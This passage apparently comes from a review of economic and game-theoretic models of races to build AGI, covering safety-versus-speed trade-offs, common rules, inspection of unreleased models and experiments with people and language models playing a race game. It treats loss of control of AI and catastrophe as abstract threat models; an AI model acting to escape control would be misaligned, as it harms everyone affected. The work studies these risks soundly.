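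The effect of further competition depends on whether the number of firms exceeds a *critical market size*. Below that size, a firm that achieves AGI can expect to benefit. Above it, firms have cut safety so far that achieving AGI has a negative expected value, but they still race. Dziuda explains in UChicago News' *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety* that a catastrophe would hit a firm whether or not it raced, so the firm "may as well participate and hope to be the one that wins".

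As a hypothetical example, suppose AGI has a 60% chance of working, which is worth 100 to the winner, and a 40% chance of causing a catastrophe, which is worth −200 to every firm. Winning the race is then worth 60 − 80 = −20, so a firm that could stop the race would do so. But if a rival is going to build the same AI anyway, staying out is worth −80, which is worse than winning.

Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, builds a model on this comparison. Two players each decide when to deploy AGI. The leader bears the cost of deployment and takes most of the prize if the AI is safe, and both suffer if it isn't. The expected loss from ruin is the same for the leader and the follower, so it doesn't affect which position a player prefers. Suppose deployment costs 10, the AI has an 80% chance of being safe, each player loses 500 in the event of ruin and the follower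 gets no share of the prize. A player does better by leading once the prize exceeds 12.5, but the expected payoff from deployment is positive only when the prize exceeds 137.5. Tan calls the range between these figures the *suicide region*. If each player would instead lose 1,000, the upper figure would rise to 262.5 and the lower one would stay the same, so greater losses from ruin would widen the range without delaying deployment.

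Tan also considers players who each believe they are the more careful one. If a player thinks its own AI is 80% likely to be safe and its rival's only 70%, it expects that deploying first would cut the chance of ruin from 30% to 20%, which is worth 50 if ruin is a loss of 500. That is more than the cost of deployment, so the player would deploy even if the prize were worth nothing. A greater fear of disaster speeds up the race in this case because it gives each player more reason to deploy before its rival.

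The size of the disaster cancels out because Tan assumes that if one player waits, the rival deploys at once and just as dangerously, so waiting protects nobody. If the rival might also wait, the extra time would improve everyone's safety, and the size of the disaster would matter again. Tan defends the assumption by limiting the argument to races already under way. The assumption fits two players about to deploy better than companies with years of work ahead of them.

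The critical market size matters for policy because extra resources have opposite effects on safety above and below it. Giving every firm more resources always brings AGI forward. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that it also makes AGI safer when there are few firms, since they use some of the extra resources for safety, but more dangerous when there are many. Limits on computing power could therefore make AGI less safe in a concentrated industry. Dziuda suggests limiting the number of competitors and then giving the remaining firms enough support to pursue both safety and capability.

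A market of a few firms with government support and no new entrants is close to the opposite of what defenders of rivalry recommend. Olson expected this sort of group to lobby for privileges, a harm that the trade-off between speed and safety doesn't capture. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues also see merit in a cautious public AI project, which could offer a safer route to AGI and encourage private firms to be more careful.

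### Separating the prize from the shared danger

A developer in these models hurries because it wants the prize and because it ignores the danger its speed creates for others. These reasons need different remedies, because a law that made each developer pay for all the harm it risked would not remove the prize. Gan (2026) tries to measure the effects of the two reasons separately in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*.

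Gan's model follows three AI labs through a *takeoff period*, which starts when AI can automate machine-learning engineering and ends when AI surpasses human scientists in every field. Each lab decides what share of its computing power to use for making its models more capable. A fixed 5% goes to safety research, and the rest goes to serving customers.

Keeping a powerful model in use adds risk every month, and training a stronger one adds risk because nobody yet knows its properties. Knowledge from safety research reduces both risks. A lab that slows down knows more about safety when each new capability arrives, but it also spends more months with models that are already dangerous. In Gan's baseline, the added knowledge reduces danger more than the extra months increase it. Gan calls the net reduction in danger from one more month of delay the *value of a month*, and a lab accepts the delay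 only if that value is high enough.

The reduction in danger a lab would require before accepting a delay depends on what it stands to lose. A common rule delays all the labs equally, so their relative positions don't change. The only cost is waiting longer for the money, which Gan puts at 0.25% a month. The labs would together accept a month's delay for any reduction in danger greater than that.

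A catastrophe would destroy all three labs' businesses, but a lab that decides alone considers only its own, which is a third of the total. Because of this hazard externality, it needs a reduction three times as large, 0.75%, before it will wait. The fear of losing ground in the contest for the prize raises the required reduction to about 8.3% in Gan's baseline, where a lab that is a year ahead of a rival has 2.5 times that rival's chance of winning.

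| | Reduction in danger needed to accept a month's delay | Computing power spent on capability research | Length of takeoff period | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three labs racing | 8.3% | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Three labs, with a prize that does not depend on speed | 0.75% | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Common rule | 0.25% | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

The common rule in the table comes close to stopping capability research. The period still lasts only 69 months under this rule because computing power doubles every six months, so even a tiny share eventually amounts to a lot. A milder rule that could delay the end of the period by no more than a year would leave the chance of catastrophe at 47%. Gan also calculates that requiring every lab to devote 25% of its computing power to safety, combined with a common rule, would lower the chance of catastrophe to 4.1%.

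The contest's share of the improvement depends on whether it is removed before or after the hazard externality. Removing the contest first lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 12%, which is 91% of the improvement from the common rule. If labs instead began by counting all the danger from their own research, while still competing for the prize, the chance would fall to 33%, and removing the contest after that would account for only 39% of the total improvement. The average over both orders is 65%. The order matters because the two forces multiply each other. A lab that counts a third of the danger will take three times as much of it for the same prize.

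In Gan's calculations, the chance of catastrophe rises from 53% with two labs to 81% with four. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues also find that more labs make matters worse. But each lab in Gan's model brings its own computing power, so a new lab doesn't take resources from the others.

### What would slow Gan's labs down

One lab acting alone achieves little. If it cuts its capability research to the level of the common rule, the other two cut theirs from 50% of their computing power to 35%, and the chance of catastrophe falls to 57%. That reduction is 27% of what the same rule would achieve if it bound all three. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues are more hopeful, and expect rivals to slow down when a firm commits convincingly to caution. In Gan's model, rivals respond to a small act of restraint by slowing down if the prize is large compared with the rest of their business, and by speeding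 up if it is small.

Gan also applies the model to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement on safety controls and audits that six AI and chip companies signed in September 2026. The accord doesn't limit speed, so each lab gains as much as before from going faster. If the audits led every lab to raise its safety share from 5% to 25%, the labs would respond by increasing capability research from 50% to 75%, the most they could then spend, and the chance of catastrophe would fall only to 54%. If the audits instead made safety research more productive, faster racing would cancel 26% to 34% of the gain. The calculations don't consider whether the audits would work as intended. They are a reason to doubt that better safety work alone would slow the race, though in the model it still makes the race considerably less dangerous.

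The most unusual result is that if all three labs published all their findings about capability immediately, each would choose the same slow pace as under a common rule. They would all work from the same frontier, so no lab could get ahead by researching faster. Each lab's research would also advance the others and add to the danger they all shared, so a lab considering more research would face the full danger with no chance of a lead.

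This is compatible with the finding of Armstrong and colleagues that openness can be dangerous, because the two models involve different kinds of openness. In Armstrong's model, teams learn how good their rivals are and can still beat them by cutting safety. In Gan's model, labs receive their rivals' discoveries, so they gain nothing by hurrying. Real labs are unlikely to share their discoveries so fully or quickly. Delaying publication by a few months would give a lab a lead for that time, and secret research would bring back the reason to race. Gan's model also leaves out the possibility that foreign developers could read the findings.

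### The inputs behind the numbers

The 18 months and the 75% in Gan's model are assumptions taken from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. The same example is the source of the three companies and the judgement that strict government limits on risk would reduce the chance of catastrophe to 40%. Gan assumes that half of the computing power goes to capability research during a race, that the prize makes up half of what the industry stands to gain and that half of the danger comes from models already in use. The model calculates the 69 months and the 6% from these inputs.

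Gan then works out how strong the contest would have to be for labs to devote half of their computing power to capability research, and uses that strength in the rest of the calculations. This method attributes to the contest whatever the other forces don't explain, including any haste that is really due to something else, such as overconfidence or fear of a foreign government.

The results also depend heavily on how dangerous full speed is. If full speed carries a 25% chance of catastrophe, a common rule lowers that chance to about 4%. The contest then accounts for 44% of the improvement on average, so the hazard externality becomes the larger cause. If the chance of catastrophe at full speed is below about 12%, no strength of contest fits the assumed race, because waiting costs and the hazard externality alone would push labs past the 50% share. Surveys of AI researchers put the typical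 estimate of the chance of catastrophe between 5% and 10%, though Gan argues that the figure for a full-speed takeoff should be higher than such general estimates.

The fit also fails if the takeoff period at full speed is shorter than about 13 months. The same total danger is then spread over fewer months, so each month spent with a powerful model is riskier and the case for delay is weaker. This is plausible, since the AI Futures Project's median forecasts run from 9 to 18 months. The labs still race in such cases. If Gan keeps the contest at its original strength, they put 95% of their computing power into capability research. If nobody learned anything from safety research, slowing down would only prolong the danger, so the labs wouldn't slow down, either on their own or under a common rule.

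In Gan's model, labs also earn nothing from their customers during the takeoff period. If a lab had to give up years of better products, both it and the people who wanted those products would lose more under the common rule. The 69 months are therefore best read as a sign of how far private and shared interests diverge in the model, and are a poor guide to how long a pause should last.

### Changing the assumptions

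All three main models assume that greater safety slows a developer down, that much of the prize goes to whoever finishes first, and that one developer's failure harms everyone.

The results of Armstrong's model depend most on how much it assumes precautions slow a team. If they slowed a team half as much, the effect would be the same as doubling µ. The chance of disaster would fall from 50% to zero for two teams that know neither team's capability, and from 67% to 42% for two that know both. If precautions made a team faster, every team would take all of them.

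Some safety work makes a product better. A coding assistant that deletes a customer's files will lose that customer, so its developer has a commercial reason to fix it. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) makes this argument about frontier developers and concludes that fierce competition should lead to considerable safety spending for many kinds of accident. But it also finds that companies neglect research on rare catastrophes, which are the danger these models are about. Customers can't notice that a catastrophe has become less likely. *Who's Driving?* (2025) adds network effects, in which one developer's safety work increases the value of another's, and finds that they can reverse the usual race.

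Safety research can also expand without slowing the development of capabilities. In *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026), Gan considers a regulator who moves computing power from customers to safety research. Capabilities arrive on the same dates, and the chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 51%, but customers get slower or scarcer service. A lab that did this alone might lose them to a rival, so competition for customers could still discourage labs from making the shift.

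Sharing the prize also reduces the danger in these models. In Gan's main model, making being early half as decisive lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 49%. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) models firms that promise in advance to give part of any enormous profit to good causes. Losing then hurts less, which has the same effect as lower enmity. In the earlier example of a leader with a capability of 1.5 and a rival with 1.2, suppose both firms pledge half the prize, and consider money going to the chosen causes 40% as bad as a disaster. The leader's safety level rises from 0.3 to 0.48. Bova and colleagues find that firms gain most from such a pledge when the race is most dangerous, but acknowledge that a winner with that much power might be able to break its promise. In Tan's example, the suicide region closes once the loser receives about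 48% of the prize, almost an equal split.

If a failure harmed only the developer responsible, its rivals could protect themselves by waiting, and a player in Tan's example would hold back until the prize reached 137.5. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, only the winner's precautions affect the danger, but a losing team's AI could cause harm too. Emery and colleagues find that the danger grows as the losers' precautions matter more. Teams that are behind take fewer precautions, and each team is tempted to leave the safety work to the others.

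The teams in Armstrong's model choose their safety level once, and the labs in Gan's keep the same research share throughout, so none of them can punish a rival for speeding up. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), Drew Fudenberg and Andrew Koh let firms respond to each other's progress.

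## Models in which rivals hold back without being forced

If one firm speeds up, its rival can do the same, so the risk of starting a race may persuade both to go slowly. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* works out when that risk is enough to hold back two AI firms that care only about profit and have no government or treaty restraining them.

### Racing and pacing

Each firm in the model chooses a development speed between 0 and 1 and can change it at any time. The *capability frontier* is the leading firm's capability. The *safety threshold* is the level of capability that safety research and public institutions can currently handle, and it rises at a fixed speed, g, slower than the firms' top speed. A disaster can happen only while the frontier is above the threshold. It could then happen at any moment, and the risk may grow as the gap widens. A disaster permanently ends both firms' profits,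 whichever firm caused it. Pausing doesn't remove the danger at once, because an AI system above the threshold stays dangerous until the threshold catches up.

A firm's profit grows at rate α as its own capability rises and shrinks at rate β as its rival's capability rises. Suppose α is 0.5, β is 0.3 and g is 0.5, with time measured in years. If both firms go at full speed, their profits grow by 0.5 − 0.3 = 0.2, or roughly 20% a year. If both keep exactly to the safety threshold, they move at half speed and their profits grow by about 10% a year.

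A firm that follows the racing strategy always goes at full speed. Under the pacing strategy, a firm's speed depends on its position. A firm that is behind races to catch up, while the leader waits for it, sometimes after sprinting briefly. Once level, the firms race up to the safety threshold and then advance only as fast as it rises. If they are slightly above the threshold, they pause, but if they are far above it, they race because they would lose too much by waiting.

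The firms must therefore weigh 10 extra percentage points of growth against the danger. The model measures this danger by an *effective hazard*, the constant yearly risk that would give racing the same value as it has under the actual, changing risk. Joint pacing is worth at least as much as joint racing if the effective hazard is at least (1 − g)(α − β), which here is 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1, or about 10% a year.

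This comparison doesn't settle what the firms will do, since two firms that both prefer pacing might still race. The next step is to find each *equilibrium*, a pair of strategies that neither firm would gain by abandoning alone. Pacing is an equilibrium at or above the same cutoff, (1 − g)(α − β). Below it, pacing isn't an equilibrium because a firm that races alone always gets at least what joint racing would give it. Racing remains an equilibrium up to a second cutoff, (1 − g)α, which is 0.25 in the example. A leader facing a rival that always races loses (1 − g)α of growth for each year it keeps to the threshold but avoids a year of danger, so it slows down alone only if the danger is greater than the lost growth.

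| Effective hazard in the example | What both firms would prefer | Which strategy is an equilibrium |
|---|---|---|
| Below 10% a year | Racing together | Racing only |
| 10% to 25% a year | Pacing together | Either |
| Above 25% a year | Pacing together | Pacing only |

Firms in the middle range can get stuck racing. With one set of numbers from the paper, two firms level at the threshold would each earn about 16% more by pacing together than by racing together. But a firm with a small lead that slows down until a determined rival catches up earns about 1.5% less than if it had kept racing.

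The hazard is low only relative to the firms' profits. In the example, both firms would choose to race under a constant 8% yearly hazard, which gives them about a 55% chance of causing a disaster within ten years. They would also have good commercial reasons to oppose a common rule that stopped them. The faster profits grow, the more risk firms accept. The combined revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic more than tripled in the first eight months of 2026, and firms that expected profits to grow even half as fast would race at hazards well above 10%. However, the model's firms count only their own lost profits, and owners who also cared about everyone else's losses would slow down sooner.

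Faster safety research makes restraint easier. If g rises from 0.5 to 0.8, the two cutoffs fall to 4% and 10%, because firms that keep to the threshold now give up less growth. Patience also favours pacing when the hazard rises as a race goes on, since patient firms care more about the dangerous later years. But even when only pacing, of the two strategies, is an equilibrium, the firms may still race, because firms following the pacing strategy race if AI is already far beyond what safety research can handle.

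Cooperation between the firms isn't always safe either. For some values in the middle range, both firms can earn more by taking turns at risky development than by pacing.

### Models that rivals cannot see

AI companies use new AI systems internally before they release them. A second version of the model adds this delay between developing a capability and deploying it, and a rival sees the capability only when the firm deploys it. A firm can then race in secret, and by the time its rival finds out and responds, the firm's lead is too large to close.

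With the numbers above, a discount rate of 30% a year and a constant hazard above the threshold, the paper's formula implies that pacing can survive a delay of up to about four months if the hazard is 11%, and about 22 months if it is 15%. If the hazard is above 25%, pacing can survive any delay, although this version uses a looser definition of equilibrium under which racing is always possible too. The paper suggests that firms could benefit from letting an outside evaluator, such as the research organisation METR, track their unreleased models. Tan is more doubtful, and expects verification to slow a race during development but make its last stage less stable.

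Inspection can also tempt a firm to wait for its rival to stop first. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models firms that cannot restart once they stop. If each sees immediately when the other stops, they stop by a predictable point, because each knows that its rival will see it stop and then stop too. If each finds out too slowly that the other has stopped, both may continue forever, which makes disaster certain.

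Fudenberg and Koh then suppose that each firm thinks its rival might be the kind that never stops. If trust is low, both race until disaster. If trust is high, two sensible firms almost always stop. At intermediate levels of trust either can happen, and a modest improvement in detection can make early stopping unstable, because a firm that would otherwise have stopped unconditionally now loses little by continuing until it has confirmed that its rival has stopped. Detection has to improve further before early stopping becomes stable again.

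### States that fall behind

One state may start behind its rival, and a state that is behind has different reasons to take risks. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe 2022) models two states that gradually learn about a dangerous technology. In each period, a state can wait, deploy the most powerful version it can build, or deploy a weaker version that it understands better. A state that reaches the highest level of knowledge can deploy the technology safely. Until then, deploying a more powerful version raises both the state's chance of winning and the risk of a disaster that harms both states. Each state would rather lose than suffer a disaster.

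Stafford and colleagues compare rival states to runners near the end of a race. A runner far behind gives up, and two who are level have little reason to cheat if they might be caught, but one slightly behind can still win by taking a shortcut. A lagging state takes this gamble when it strongly fears losing and its existing technology works well enough to give it a real chance. Catching up then reduces the danger, because the state can get the same power from a version of the technology it understands better. If the states are less hostile, or the lagging state's technology is poor, the laggard waits, and a close race is more dangerous than an uneven one.

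That complicates the finding of Armstrong and colleagues that close races are the most dangerous. The teams in their model cannot wait and learn, whereas two evenly matched states in this model can each hope to master the technology first and use it safely. Greater hostility between rivals never helps in either model.

Better safety can make this kind of race more dangerous. In one example, both states avoid deploying their most powerful version while each attempt carries more than about a 20% chance of disaster. Once safety research lowers that chance to just under 17%, both deploy it at every stage, and the danger over the whole race rises. Further improvements reduce the danger, because both states are already deploying. In Fudenberg and Koh's pacing model, faster safety research instead encourages developers to hold back, because they lose less by waiting. Whether safety research encourages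 restraint therefore depends partly on whether it rewards waiting or makes an early gamble more attractive. Stafford and colleagues calculate only the least dangerous way each race could go, so badly coordinated states could do worse.

### Paying a rival to stay out

A leader can give a laggard a reason not to gamble. *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022) models an agreement in which the leader shares an older discovery each time it makes a new one, and in return the laggard does no research of its own. The laggard gets useful technology without having to develop it, and the leader is sure to reach the decisive breakthrough first. If either breaks the agreement, both go back to racing.

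The size of the gap matters because both sides must gain from the agreement. In one of Stafford and Trager's examples, the agreement works if the laggard is two discoveries behind. If the laggard is only one behind, it would rather try to overtake, and if it is three or more behind, the leader has so little to fear that it would stop sharing. They find this middle range when the breakthrough matters a great deal and ordinary advances are also fairly valuable. If ordinary advances bring little benefit, a laggard that is far enough behind may drop out.

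A leader can sometimes persuade a laggard to stay out of a race by sharing technology when offering money would fail. A laggard that accepts money falls further behind every year, until the leader can stop paying without fear of a race. The laggard expects this and refuses the money. Sharing technology keeps the gap constant, so the laggard can still threaten to rejoin the race. The agreement can hold even when the leader cannot see whether the laggard is doing secret research, provided that the breakthrough is probably far off or accidents are likely and severe.

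The model's historical example is the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, under which countries without nuclear weapons promised not to acquire them. Several countries that could have built a bomb within a decade objected to the first American and Soviet draft, and negotiators then added guarantees of help with civilian nuclear technology. This evidence is mixed, because some studies find that countries receiving such help are more likely to seek weapons. For AI, the harder problem may be that the leader in the model never slows down, so the laggard must agree to come second in a contest whose winner may gain great power over it.

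### What it helps to know about a rival

Public knowledge of capabilities is dangerous mainly in races that small leads decide. In *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023) expect small leads to matter most when a new technology improves on an existing one, because it is then fairly clear how resources turn into success. Luck matters more when researchers must search through many possible ideas.

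If powerful AI comes mainly from enlarging today's models, two states that learn they are evenly matched might become more reckless. This complicates the case for inspection. A firm in Fudenberg and Koh's models needs to know whether its rival is still racing, but an inspector who can find that out will usually also learn how capable the rival's AI is. An inspection agreement might be safer if inspectors reported only whether a lab had kept to an agreed limit.

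### Is the AI race a prisoner's dilemma?

People who think restraint is impossible usually describe the AI race as a contest in which each side should race no matter what the other does. *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, an essay by a philosophy teacher, quotes two of them. Leopold Aschenbrenner argued in 2024 that a treaty would be unstable because breaking it would be so easy and the reward so large. Hunter Ash thinks deterrence cannot work as it does with nuclear weapons, because building a superintelligence is the same act as using it. In Ash's view, restraint would make sense only if the chance of disaster were well above 50%.

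The essay's model has two sides that each decide whether to build. If neither builds, nothing changes. If one builds alone, it wins unless it loses control of its AI, and losing control is a disaster for both. If disaster is nine times as bad as winning is good, then for a side that trusts the other to hold back, building and holding back are equally good when the chance of disaster is 10%. Below 10% the game is a prisoner's dilemma, and above 10% it is a stag hunt, in which neither side wants to break an agreement that it trusts the other to keep. Ash's 50% would be right only if disaster were no worse than winning is good.

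Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) reach a similar result in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, published by RAND. In their model, two countries choose between steady development and acceleration. The first to build AGI gets A and the second gets B, but if either accelerates, both lose c because of the added danger. A country that develops steadily while its rival accelerates has a probability x, less than one half, of building AGI first. The game is a prisoner's dilemma if (0.5 − x)(A − B) is greater than c, and a coordination game like the stag hunt if it is less than c.

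Suppose A is 100, B is 20 and x is 30%. If its rival holds back, a country that accelerates raises its chance of winning from 50% to 70%, which is worth 0.2 × 80 = 16. It will keep to steady development if the added danger reduces its expected payoff by more than 16. But if its rival accelerates anyway, the country faces the danger whatever it does, so it accelerates too. Tan's model assumes this second case.

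In the essay's model, fear of losing doesn't change the 10% crossover, but it does mean each side must be surer that the other will hold back. With a 15% chance of disaster, and losing as bad as winning is good, a side should hold back if it is more than 63% sure that the other will. If losing is four times as bad, it needs to be more than 81% sure.

Commenters on the essay questioned how leaders would value the outcomes. A leader who thought superintelligence might greatly extend human life could value winning more, which would make a prisoner's dilemma more likely. The essay assumes that only the winner's AI can cause a disaster. If a loser's AI could cause one too, holding back might be best for each side even when the other builds superintelligence.

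There may also be no dilemma, because both players may prefer joint racing to joint restraint. Game theorists call this *Deadlock*. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) uses a game in which each single round has this form. Two players who are always safe earn a total of 59 each, while two who are always unsafe would earn 68 each if nothing went wrong. Restraint becomes better for both only when unsafe players have more than about a 13% chance of losing everything. Fudenberg and Koh's firms are in the same position below the lower cutoff. Better communication wouldn't help there, because neither firm wants an agreement to slow down. To slow them down, someone would have to impose a common rule or change what they stand to gain.

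The two sides need not face the same incentives either. In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) model states that differ in capability and choose between a full pause and a race with a 15% chance of catastrophe. In some cases both states pause, in others both race, and in others they would pause if they trusted each other. In still other cases, the leader wants to pause, but the laggard races because it sees a chance to overtake. Assuring the laggard that the leader has paused would not help then, and might encourage it to race. Roussel and colleagues argue that a moratorium is becoming more plausible as fear of losing control grows. They rely mainly on open letters and opinion polls, which are weak evidence of how the American or Chinese government would weigh catastrophe against defeat.

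Whether countries hold back also depends on how far away AGI is. In the repeated version of the RAND model, countries earn money from ordinary AI until AGI arrives, and each can punish the other for accelerating by accelerating from then on. The threat is weak if AGI could arrive next year, because little time remains for punishment. It is stronger if AGI is far away, but only if countries earn more in the meantime when both develop steadily than when both accelerate. This condition is hard to meet because better models usually bring in more money.

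Secrecy can create a prisoner's dilemma where none existed. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, two firms at an 11% hazard both prefer pacing. If they deploy new models within four months, it is in each firm's interest to keep pacing as long as it expects the other to. If they keep models hidden for six months, each gains by racing in secret, even though it knows its rival will eventually find out and respond. Inspectors with access to unreleased models would then both reassure the firms and remove the head start that makes secret racing worthwhile.

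## What experiments and expert panels show

In formal race models, developers work out which choice benefits them most and then make it. Experiments can test whether real people behave this way under competitive pressure, although the participants are usually students or online workers playing for a few pounds.

### A race between two imaginary companies

For *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Elias Fernández Domingos and The Anh Han recruited people online and paired them as rival technology companies. In each round, both players chose a Safe or an Unsafe move without knowing the other's choice. A Safe move took a company one step forward, and an Unsafe move took it 1.5 steps. Unsafe moves also earned more in each round. Two Safe players earned 1 unit each and two Unsafe players earned 2 each, while an Unsafe player facing a Safe one earned 2.4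 and left the rival with 0.6. From the fifth round onwards, each round had a 20% chance of being the last. Whoever was ahead at the end won 100 units, worth £2, and tied players split the prize.

Only players who won or tied risked a setback, which would wipe out everything they had earned in the race. The maximum risk was 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group, and a player's risk rose with their share of Unsafe moves. For example, a winner in the 60% group who had played Unsafe in half the rounds had a 30% chance of losing everything. The loser got no prize but kept the small earnings from each round.

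The table shows the expected earnings of players who make the same move in every round, and then what the 338 people in the main analysis did from the second round onwards.

| Maximum risk | Both Safe | Both Unsafe | Unsafe against a Safe rival | Safe against an Unsafe rival | Actual share of Unsafe moves |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 59 | 61 | 109 | 5 | 64% |
| 60% | 59 | 27 | 49 | 5 | 56% |
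| 90% | 59 | 7 | 12 | 5 | 56% |

Domingos and Han's two main preregistered predictions were that people would play Safe more often at 90% than at 60%, and that each person's taste for risk would be related to how often they played Unsafe. Neither prediction held. The two groups played Unsafe equally often, even though a winner in the 90% group who played Unsafe 56% of the time had about a 50% chance of losing everything. Participants' choices among six gambles before the race did not predict their moves in it.

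Domingos and Han added the 10% group later, and it did play Unsafe more often. People may take more risks when the danger is low enough to ignore. But the groups took part at different times over more than a year, and 69% of the 10% group came from South Africa, compared with 23% of the 60% group. Once the analysis adjusts for nationality, age, sex and taste for risk, the difference is no longer statistically clear.

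### What went with the risky moves

Domingos and Han then searched the data for patterns they had not predicted. The clearest was that people copied their rivals. Among participants who had just played Safe, those whose rival had just played Unsafe had about 80% higher odds of playing Unsafe next, enough to raise a 50% chance to about 65%. The effect is smaller in the statistical model that Domingos and Han registered in advance, which accounts for some pairs playing Unsafe more than others. In that model, a 50% chance rises only to 57%, and the effect just misses the usual threshold for significance.

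The evidence about falling behind is weaker than the paper's title suggests. After a round in which both players had chosen Safe, the one further behind was more likely to play Unsafe, but this result was barely statistically significant in one version of the analysis and not significant in another. After a player's own Unsafe move, by contrast, players who were ahead were slightly more likely to play Unsafe again. Cautious people also tended to end up behind, because only Unsafe moves could put anyone ahead, so the effect of being behind is hard to separate from the players' existing habits. The experiment therefore gives little reason to expect that trailing AI companies take more risks.

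The experiment's most important limitation is that every participant had a rival. Unsafe moves earned more in every round whatever the other player did, so people playing alone might have chosen them just as often. The experiment shows how people behave in a race, but not how competition changes their behavior. Domingos and Han acknowledge that they did not vary the rival or the reward for outpacing the rival. Their recommendation that policy focus on reducing competitive pressure may be right, but the experiment did not test it.

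The game also has no hazard externality, because an Unsafe move never endangers the other player. The loser even escapes the risk. Domingos and Han calculate that at a 90% maximum risk, the best of four simple strategies is to start Safe and then copy the rival, which against an aggressive rival leaves a player half a step behind and out of danger. In the main formal models, by contrast, a disaster ruins the losers too. People's willingness to gamble with their own winnings is therefore weak evidence of how freely they would risk everyone else's safety.

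### Language models in the same race

In *Humans Are More Diverse*, Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026) had seven language models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic play the same game, each against itself. Over the first five rounds, people played Unsafe 56% of the time. OpenAI's GPT-5-nano (17%) and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 (22%) and Claude Opus 5 (33%) played it less often, while Google's three models played it more often (73% to 83%). OpenAI's GPT-5.4-nano came closest to people, at 54%.

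The models were much less varied than people. Pham and colleagues grouped the games by their sequences of moves and found eleven common patterns. People produced all eleven, while 95% of GPT-5-nano's games fell into three, all of them mostly Safe. The models also responded differently to risk. Claude Opus 5 played Unsafe almost always when the maximum risk was 10% and almost never when it was 90%. Over the same range, Gemini 3 Flash's rate of Unsafe play fell from 100% to 54%, while GPT-5-nano's stayed between 12% and 15%.

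A model's caution depended heavily on its instructions. In some games, Pham and colleagues added a description of the company's executive, using one of six levels from very cautious to very fond of risk. Going from the most cautious description to the most risk-loving raised the share of Unsafe moves by 50 to 98 percentage points. A company that let an AI system make such decisions could therefore make it careful or reckless by changing the description.

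It isn't clear that the models understood the game. Pham and colleagues tested comprehension thoroughly only in Qwen2.5-7B, a small model that was not among the seven. It recalled the rules correctly 97% of the time but worked out the new state of the race after a move only 22% of the time, and the expected payoff 17% of the time. When letters replaced the words "Safe" and "Unsafe", its choices depended partly on which letter stood for which move. Some models may likewise have reacted to the wording of the options without weighing the risks.

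Pham and colleagues also ran races with three, four and five players, in which GPT-5-nano played Unsafe 16%, 27% and 22% of the time, respectively, and GPT-5.4-nano 84%, 87% and 84%. Several formal models predict that more rivals bring more danger, but these figures are a poor test of that prediction because adding players also changed the payoffs and made the instructions longer.

### Does competition make people behave worse?

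Other experiments do include a comparison group. In the best known, from 2013, the economists Armin Falk and Nora Szech offered people a choice between €10 and the life of a laboratory mouse. The mice were surplus animals that would otherwise have died, and the experimenters bought and looked after the ones that participants saved. Some participants decided alone. Others bargained in pairs over how to split €20, and the mouse died if they reached a deal. Sellers in these pairs were more likely to let the mouse die for €10 or less than people who decided alone. In a market with several buyers and sellers, the price of a mouse's life fell sharply. Falk and Szech concluded that markets tend to lower moral values.

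Bartling, Fehr and Özdemir (2020), in *Does Market Interaction Erode Moral Values?*, noticed that the people who decided alone did so once, while the bargainers played ten rounds. Falk and Szech used the lowest price each seller would accept in any round. Someone with a 10% chance of giving in each round has a 65% chance of giving in at least once in ten rounds, with or without a market.

Bartling and colleagues therefore ran four versions of the experiment in Zurich, in which people decided alone or bargained, either once or ten times. Anyone who took the money gave up a donation that would have paid for a leprosy patient's operation in India. Bartling and colleagues found the same difference as Falk and Szech between people who decided alone once and people who bargained ten times. But the other two groups showed that repetition, not the market, had caused it.

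This weakens the case against markets, but it isn't entirely reassuring about AI. A developer must also decide repeatedly whether to finish its tests. If repetition alone makes people less scrupulous, removing the developer's rivals would not solve the problem. The pairs in these experiments were also more partners in a deal than rivals, since neither could take a customer from the other.

Huber, Dreber and colleagues (2023), in *Competition and moral behavior*, tested rivalry more directly and on a much larger scale. They asked independent research teams to design online experiments on whether competition affects moral behaviour, and ran 45 of the designs with 18,123 participants. Each design randomly assigned people to a competitive version or a control version. In one design, people reported how many puzzles they had solved and earned 10p for each. In the competitive version, they could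 win another 70p by reporting more than someone else, so lying could earn them more. In another design, the person in a group of 25 who completed the most of a simple computer task won £10, and everyone then chose how much of 50p to give to charity.

On average, competition made behaviour worse by 0.086 standard deviations, less than half of what researchers usually call a small effect. A randomly chosen person from the competitive groups would behave worse than a randomly chosen person from the control groups about 52% of the time, compared with 50% if competition had no effect.

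Huber and colleagues estimate that the true effect varies between designs with a standard deviation of about 0.17, twice the size of the average effect. If the effects follow a bell curve, competition would improve behaviour in about three designs out of ten. A single experiment chosen at random could plausibly find anything from a worsening of 0.48 to an improvement of 0.31, so one striking result, such as the one with mice, is weak evidence about competition in general. The teams also rated one another's designs, and the better-rated half showed no clear effect.

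In 26 of the designs, behaving badly improved a participant's chance of winning, much as skipping tests might help an AI developer. In the other 19, it did not affect who won. Huber and colleagues found no clear difference between the two groups, but with so few designs they could easily have missed one. The stakes were also tiny, and participants competed with strangers.

These results are evidence against the idea that competition generally corrupts people. They barely weaken the race models, because in those models people can cut safety without becoming less moral.

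### An experiment that would isolate competition

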